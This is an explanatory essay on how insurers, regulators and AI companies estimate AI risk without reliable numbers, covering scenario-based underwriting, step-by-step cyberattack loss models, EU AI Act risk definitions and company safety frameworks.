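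The nearest worked example is about self-driving cars, which are also learning systems. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared early and late release in 500 possible futures. The futures differed in how fast the cars improved, how quickly people bought them and how much people drove, among other things. In one comparison, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect, the cars save 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, so a regulator who trusted the model could choose it without knowing which future was most likely.

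Much of the advantage came from assuming learning by doing, in which cars become safe faster when more of them are on the road. Experience since then suggests that a small fleet can also become safe. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Developers may therefore have learned more by waiting than the model assumed, although people kept dying in ordinary cars in the meantime.

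Kalra, whose husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people. She warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths, and she thought the right time was probably somewhere in between. The 500 futures don't seem to include such a backlash. They also don't seem to include a fault in shared software that makes every car fail on the same day, and early release might not have come out ahead if that happened.

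## How do insurers, regulators and AI companies act without reliable numbers?

Insurers want good estimates of risk because they lose money if they charge too little. When they don't trust their estimates, they can refuse to cover a risk, limit what they will pay or charge more. All of these decisions depend on numbers, even if nobody writes them down.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving an AI system because the policy didn't exclude it. The industry calls this "silent" cover, and insurers are now withdrawing it. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, which pay when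 a business harms somebody else. The regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, and some exclusions took effect as early as January 2026.

PYMNTS takes insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage as a sign that they can't price the risk. One person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said that an insurer has to be willing to accept the exposure for the premium it collects. Without exclusions, the person said, underwriters (the staff who decide what to insure and at what price) "might just walk away from the risk". Another expected competition to make some insurers hesitate to add exclusions. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the United States government to help build a market for AI insurance, which he thinks could speed up adoption. Anthropic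 warned in its 2026 securities filing that a catastrophe could exceed insurance capacity.

An insurer that says it can't price a risk has still compared the risk with a price. Let *a* be the claims it expects from AI under one policy, *k* the cost of keeping money in reserve for a bad year, and *m* the most that the customer would pay for AI cover. Selling the cover makes sense if

*m* > *a* + *k*.

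An insurer that excludes AI to protect its profits therefore believes that *a* + *k* is larger than *m*. If it previously gave silent cover at no extra charge, it was treating *a* + *k* as close to zero.

The exclusion doesn't show that the insurer expects many claims, because *k* can be much larger than *a*. Suppose 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about €10 million a year and will rarely pay more than twice that. If one fault would trigger all the claims together, the average is still €10 million a year, but the insurer will typically pay nothing for centuries and then owe €10 billion at once. The insurer could therefore refuse this business even if it agreed with its customers about how likely a claim is.

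We can learn more from an insurer's prices when its payments are capped. Suppose an insurer charges €10,000 a year to cover AI losses of up to €1 million, and €14,000 to cover losses of up to €2 million. The second million of cover costs €4,000. If the insurer expects at least to break even on that million, it must think the chance of a loss of €2 million or more is at most 0.4%, because 0.4% of €1 million is €4,000. It doesn't need to estimate how far losses could exceed €2 million, because it will never pay more than that.

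Exclusions and caps leave the uninsured part of a loss with the company that used the AI, the people it harmed or the government, and they do not prevent any harm.

### Estimating losses from invented attacks

Insurers also withdrew from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001. In 2002 Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest losses and insurers must report what they stand to lose. Carpenter and colleagues quote the Atlanta car bomb scenario from the programme's 2024 request for data, which specifies 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light south-westerly wind carrying the caesium about 10 kilometres. Insurers must estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for every insured worker in the area.

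The scenario is specific enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers are inside the area. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the government supplies the scenario and the insurers estimate the damage, without anyone having to give a probability. This shows whether an insurer could survive the attack, but not what it should charge or how much anyone should spend to prevent it.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has proposed doing the same for AI. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the government should run this exercise for the most severe AI risks. His earlier paper with colleagues describes a fuller procedure that includes probabilities:

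1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or part of the government, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an expected loss and publishes it along with the story.
5. The agency writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

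They recommend stories that show what could have prevented a disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent, gets into a laboratory and contaminates twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system shuts down. The AI system could have refused to help, or the laboratory could have kept the terrorist out. If underwriters priced the story with and without one of these precautions, the difference would estimate what that precaution is worth, which a figure for the total risk can't do.

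They also recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, so that a frightened writer can't decide how probable the story is. Good writing may still sway the underwriters. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a less detailed version of it, although adding a detail can never make a story more likely.

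### What Carpenter's model shows

Carpenter and colleagues support the procedure with a mathematical model in which each catastrophe is unimagined, imagined or already observed. Writing a story about a catastrophe moves it from unimagined to imagined. If a catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes a loss of ξ each time, its expected loss is λ × ξ a year. The agency adds up the expected losses from all imagined or observed catastrophes.

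Suppose the underwriters have priced three imagined catastrophes. They expect one that costs €1 billion every 100 years, one that costs €10 billion every 200 years and one that costs €100 billion every 1,000 years. The expected losses are €10 million, €50 million and €100 million a year, or €160 million in total. An analyst who writes no scenarios might still notice a share π of this risk, and would therefore underestimate it by

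(1 − π) × €160 million.

If π is a quarter, the analyst misses €120 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. If the analyst gradually gets better at noticing risks without writing scenarios, the procedure helps most in its early rounds.

But the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, not the true figure. Suppose the true figure is €50 million a year and the underwriters estimate €160 million. An analyst who notices only a quarter of their total estimates €40 million, which is much closer. The proof therefore shows that writing scenarios raises the analyst's estimate, but it doesn't show that the higher estimate is more accurate unless the underwriters are roughly right.

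The model allows for mistakes by the underwriters, but assumes that these average out to zero. Insurers can correct their estimates for house fires because fires keep happening, but a shared bias about a catastrophe that never happens could last for decades. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, that nobody forgets a story once someone has written it, and that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another. Carpenter and colleagues worry about overestimates that might lead a regulator to ban or delay AI, and they expect detailed stories to restrain excessive fear as well as complacency.

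### Breaking an attack into steps

Other researchers start with harms that already happen and estimate how much AI adds to them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. To find the chance of success, the model divides the attack into steps and multiplies the probability of each step, given that the attacker has completed the one before.

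One model covers criminal groups that break into medium-sized companies through unpatched software, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The table gives the main estimates before accounting for any effect of AI. The low and high values are 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Quantity | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
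| Chance of breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running harmful code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Five other steps, such as copying the data out, have most likely values between 80% and 90%. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year. About 6.4% of these, or 128, get as far as encrypting the data, and about 38 end in a payment. The groups in the scenario hope for an average ransom of about $100,000, which would bring them $3.8 million a year. That total excludes the victims' other costs.

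Multiplying all the low values gives one payment in about 80 years, and multiplying all the high values gives over 4,000 a year. Neither extreme is plausible, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues therefore have a computer repeatedly pick a random value from each range and multiply the values together. The results form a curve showing how likely each level of loss is. In each run, all the values come from one expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may also be pessimistic about the others.

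To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular test problems. This took so long that the experts covered only the ransomware risk model. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. With 2025 AI, the estimated risk was higher in seven of the nine risk models. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. In the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

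The data behind the starting estimates are poor, because criminals don't report failed attacks. The figure of ten groups comes from a chain of assumptions about how many of some 700 criminals or gangs are organised, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through unpatched software. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues think roughly 3,000 people were involved, which would mean over 160,000 attempts each, compared with about 20 a year in their model. The source probably counted every scan or malicious email as an attempt.

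More fundamentally, the method can't easily handle new kinds of attack. If nobody attempts an attack today, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. The models also leave out most of the ways defenders might respond and don't separately estimate rare but enormous losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help people compare risks and find exactly where they disagree.

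### The European definition of risk

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems, puts mandatory requirements on those it classes as high-risk and leaves most others alone. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues showed in August 2026 that the choice of method can change which systems count as high-risk. Under the three readings they describe, a regulator could multiply probability by severity, screen systems by severity and consider probability only for the most severe, or screen by probability first.

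Take three invented systems.

| System | Yearly chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam control | 1 in 1,000,000 | €10 billion | €10,000 |
| Hospital triage | 1 in 100 | €20 million | €200,000 |
| Sorting job applications | 1 in 2 | €100,000 | €50,000 |

If "high-risk" means an expected harm above €30,000 a year, the triage and job systems qualify. A regulator who first selects harms above €1 million, then drops those less likely than 1 in 10 million, would choose dam control and triage. A regulator who first selects harms with at least a 10% chance would choose only the job system. Gasiola and colleagues cite the Act's general ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places as an example of putting severity first, because the ban doesn't depend on how often this use would cause harm.

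The probability of harm depends on what people count. A popular chatbot's risk can look negligible per conversation even if harm within a year is almost certain. A company could also estimate the probability by dividing the number of harms it has seen by the number of cases it has examined. If it has recorded no harms, the estimate is zero, which gives it a reason not to look for any. Gasiola and colleagues call such tactics "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. Requiring companies to report an upper bound would remove the incentive not to look. By the rule of three, a company that has found no harm in 100 cases would have to report 3%, while one that has found none in 10,000 could report 0.03%.

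Severity is hard to measure when the harm is to a right such as privacy. The European Commission said while preparing the Act that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. But courts put numbers on rights when they have to. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad, though compensation for one case can't simply be multiplied by millions of users. Officials can also rank harms without pricing them, as the Act does when it lists high-risk uses.

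Governments that can't give exact figures often use broad bands of likelihood and impact. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites Britain's National Risk Register, which uses such bands to place threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one chart. The ministry could place AI on a chart like this even if its advisers could give only ranges. But a band can hide large differences. If one square covers yearly chances of 1% to 5% and losses of €1 billion to €10 billion, two threats in it could have expected losses of €10 million and €500 million a year.

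### What AI companies promise

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will look for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of these against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

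None of the companies stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI and xAI gave figures for severity, but not for the probability they would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as blocking at least 99% of attempts to bypass them.

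Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one through the precautions it chooses. If it rejects a further safeguard after weighing the costs and benefits to society, it must believe the safeguard would reduce the risk by less than the break-even probability. Outsiders can't check that belief if the company never states it.

The grades measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. The graders work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes this style of risk management and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The graders published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores. The absence of a stated probability is easier to check than the scores and depends much less on the graders' judgement.

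The frameworks have also changed since the review. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

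A safety case improves on a list of tests because it makes a company explain its decision. But it can't show that a risk is acceptable until someone has decided how much risk to accept. It can also look stronger than it is. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the chance that all are true is about 82%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the company would have to be about 99.95% sure of each claim. Touzet and colleagues write that safety cases don't try to cover every way in which harm could happen, and recommend using separate risk models as evidence in safety cases.

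### Should there be a numerical limit?

Touzet and colleagues describe one way to regulate with numbers, in which developers model their risks, independent experts check the models, and a regulator compares the results with a limit set in advance. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements that certain things must not happen. Firm guarantees are harder to give for AI because its developers don't design its inner workings piece by piece.

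Supporters of numerical limits say that such limits make promises testable. If a company changes "one in 10,000" to "one in 1,000", everyone can see that it has weakened its standard, but they can't tell whether a change from "acceptable" to "appropriate" does the same. Numbers can also expose a bad model. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on method, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the damage doesn't rise, the model's makers know they have to explain why the prediction failed.

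The main objection to a numerical risk limit is that it is useless if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a model causes a disaster, and experts put the chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100. That range supports both a developer who says the model meets the limit and a critic who says it doesn't. A numerical limit also rewards companies for choosing methods that give low estimates, and it may give a guess more authority than it deserves. Limits on measurable things, such as the share of attempts a safeguard blocks, avoid some of these problems but may control the wrong thing, since a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts does little against an attacker who keeps trying.

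I think this objection is a good reason not to treat an estimate as proof of safety, but a weak reason not to state a limit. How much risk to accept is a judgement about values, and a government or company can make it without being able to predict what an AI system will do. The regulator must then decide whether uncertainty counts against the developer, which can matter as much as the limit itself. If it requires the top of the estimated range to be below the limit, the model in the example fails until its developer produces better evidence. If it requires only the best guess to be below the limit, the model might pass on the same evidence.

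The regulator also has to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. To keep the total risk from 100 models at 1 in 10,000 a year, it would have to hold each model to about 1 in a million.
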